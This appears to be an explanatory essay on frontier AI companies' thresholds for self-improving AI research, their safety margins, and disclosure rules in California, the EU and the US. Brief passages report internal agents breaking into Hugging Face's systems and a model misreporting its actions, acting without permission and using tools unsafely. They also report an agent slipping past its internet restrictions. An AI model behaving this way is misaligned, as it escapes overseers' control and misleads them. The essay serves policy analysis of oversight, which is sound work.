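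| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | "Critical": a superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |
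| Test | The company's overall judgement, with no tests fixed in advance | Automated tests of research and programming, followed by closer study | Early-warning tests, which the company repeats as models improve |
| Safety margin | No fixed distance | A lower level, "High", should come first | An alert level, meant to be reached before the threshold is |
| Response | Tighter security, full logs of AI development, and risk reports that outsiders review | Safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release the model | Security against well-resourced state hackers, and a written safety argument before large-scale use inside the company |

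These are closer to descriptions of a laboratory that AI has already transformed than to early signs that it will. By the time AI can replace every researcher at Anthropic, it may well already be general AI, at least for work on a computer. Etzioni made the same objection to the Turing test, which he said a machine would pass too late for the result to be a warning. Most of the warning therefore has to come from the safety margin.

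Anthropic's early policy called for tests that would catch a dangerous ability while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the level of concern. If effective compute grows tenfold to fiftyfold a year, as Epoch AI's estimates imply, it would grow sixfold in five and a half to nine months. In October 2024 the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. Forecasters of emergent abilities face the same problem.

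In 2025 Anthropic had two thresholds for AI research. The lower one, which would have been reached first, was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. The current policy has only the higher one, although Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure.

OpenAI's margin is the gap between its two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High when it helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. That could happen well before Critical, but nobody knows how long before. One of the two signs of Critical is also slow to confirm. If AI progress were running at five times its 2024 speed, the company would make 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate during the three months it spent confirming the speedup.

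### What happens when a model gets close

Anthropic found that a threshold can become harder to judge as a model approaches it, even though the evidence is no longer hypothetical. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for entry-level research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and needed "assessments that are more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It responded by publishing a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for more capable models whether or not they crossed the threshold.

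The current threshold for speed, twice the earlier pace, could be just as hard to judge. Anthropic measured a speedup of 1.9 times, but that estimate is uncertain enough that the true figure could be above or below the threshold. Anthropic would also have to compare the new pace with its fastest sustained progress without much help from AI, and find it plausible that automation explains much of the difference. Reasonable people could disagree about each of these judgments.

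Companies have also set different thresholds. If automation tripled the speed of AI progress for a year, that would cross Anthropic's threshold for pace but fall far short of OpenAI's. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique published online, points out that OpenAI never explains what separates a superhuman research scientist from today's narrower superhuman systems. It also notes that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks before release, but not for self-improvement. OpenAI's framework calls for halting development at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. The critique objects that nobody has defined "adequate", which leaves the decision to the company that would lose most by stopping.

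Cybersecurity gives the clearest example of a threshold that worked as a public warning. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, while working on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had rated its newest public model as High. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the break-in didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert thought Critical might require a more severe attack, such as one that gives the attacker control of a computer's operating system.

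OpenAI later announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in a new model. The company wrote that it had reached this conclusion only the night before and was sharing it because the public and security specialists should know about a possible shift. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, named the upcoming model as Astra and described the evidence as preliminary. GPT-6 Astra came out in September. Outsiders therefore had a few weeks' notice before anyone outside the company could use the ability, but only because OpenAI chose to tell them. The announcement also concerned hacking rather than general AI.

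Later that month, a test result led OpenAI to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest about which actions it had taken. It also went ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained the decision in an interview reproduced in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. She said there was a trade-off between keeping a model within the scope of its task and getting it to persist when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent but fell short of the standard for safety.

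This is good evidence that a company will postpone a product launch because of a test, even just before its annual developer conference. The test measured alignment, however, and a model can pass or fail it whether or not it is close to general AI. The delay was short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

Cancelling a release also does little about risks inside the company. Many of that summer's publicly known incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never meant to release. The week before shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI paused training on its most capable models because an agent had found a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. That pause is a more relevant precedent than the cancelled release for someone worried about AI that speeds up AI research.

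### What companies have to disclose

A theory of how the cortex works would probably have appeared in a journal, where anyone could read it. The strongest AI models, and the best measurements of them, start out inside companies. Governments have responded with disclosure rules and agreements, but much of the information goes to officials or company boards rather than the public.

| Source of the duty | What developers provide | Who receives it |
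|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report when they release a new frontier model | The public |
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months, and reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days | The state's emergency services office |
| EU code of practice | A safety framework, a report on each model covered, and reports of serious incidents | The EU's AI Office, with public summaries in some cases |
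| White House accord | A plan for technical controls, and reports from an outside auditor | The public gets the plan and a committee of the board gets the reports |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Early access to the most capable models | Federal agencies |

SB 53 is unusual because it covers models that a company uses only internally. A company that kept a powerful research model to itself would still have to summarise the catastrophic risks for the state. But the public can't demand to see those summaries, and the law doesn't require companies to report when research speeds up.

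The EU code comes closest to requiring advance warning. Companies that sign it agree to estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have built, and to explain the assumptions behind the estimate. Each company defines its own tiers and sends its estimate to the AI Office. This commitment resembles the National Science and Technology Council's 2016 recommendation that companies tell the government if they expected to reach a milestone soon. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets the Californian and European requirements. The contents page lists tiers for cyber attacks, mass-casualty weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but none specifically for self-improvement.

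The American federal measures are voluntary. The June order asks developers to let agencies examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days and that a classified benchmark determines which models qualify. The government may learn that a model has passed an important level without disclosing what that level was.

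The September accord has four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. Trump called it morally binding, Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports, and said AI firms should police themselves. It had no dates until 3 December, when the six companies agreed to some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

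- **By 31 December 2026**, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for its technical controls.
- **By 31 January 2027**, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The auditors have no deadline. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the government has not appointed a common auditor or chosen a testing method, so two companies could both pass audits that checked quite different things. The auditors' job is to find out whether the controls work. An auditor could do that well without asking how much faster the company's research has become, although the same access would make that easy to find out.

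### How much can outsiders see anyway?

People outside the companies can see some of the warning signs. A data centre large enough to train a leading model is visible in satellite images years before the training is finished. Competition pushes companies to release good models quickly, and anyone can then test them. Rivals copy the methods within months. Employees resign and talk to journalists, and companies like to announce impressive results, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, soon after they get them. OpenAI also publishes the success rates of its own research agents.

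Levin and Maas's advice to watch how insiders behave has also become easier to follow. In 2020 no laboratory had the multibillion-dollar annual funding they were watching for, but in 2025 OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round. That meets their test, though investors might put that much into a very profitable product that falls well short of general AI.

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it had already finished the initial training of GPT-4, a much stronger model that it released the following March. For about seven months before GPT-4's release, a few hundred people had a better idea of what was coming than anyone else, including most AI researchers. Companies now release new versions much more often, so the delay between training and release is probably shorter for many models. But Sergey Brin's remark that Google would be a couple of models ahead by the time people heard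 him suggests that some delay remains.

A fixed delay in releasing models hides more progress when progress is faster. At METR's latest rate, the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, so a company whose internal models are six months ahead of its public ones can handle tasks about three times as long with them. An outsider who knows about the lead can allow for it. But if automation made AI progress five times as fast, six months would bring two and a half years of progress at the old rate, and the latest public model would be a poor guide to what the company had.

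The company might also stop releasing its best models so quickly. Chips used to serve customers can't run experiments at the same time, and a model that greatly speeds up research could be worth more inside the laboratory than on sale. Outsiders would still see the data centres, but they couldn't tell from the buildings that their use had changed.
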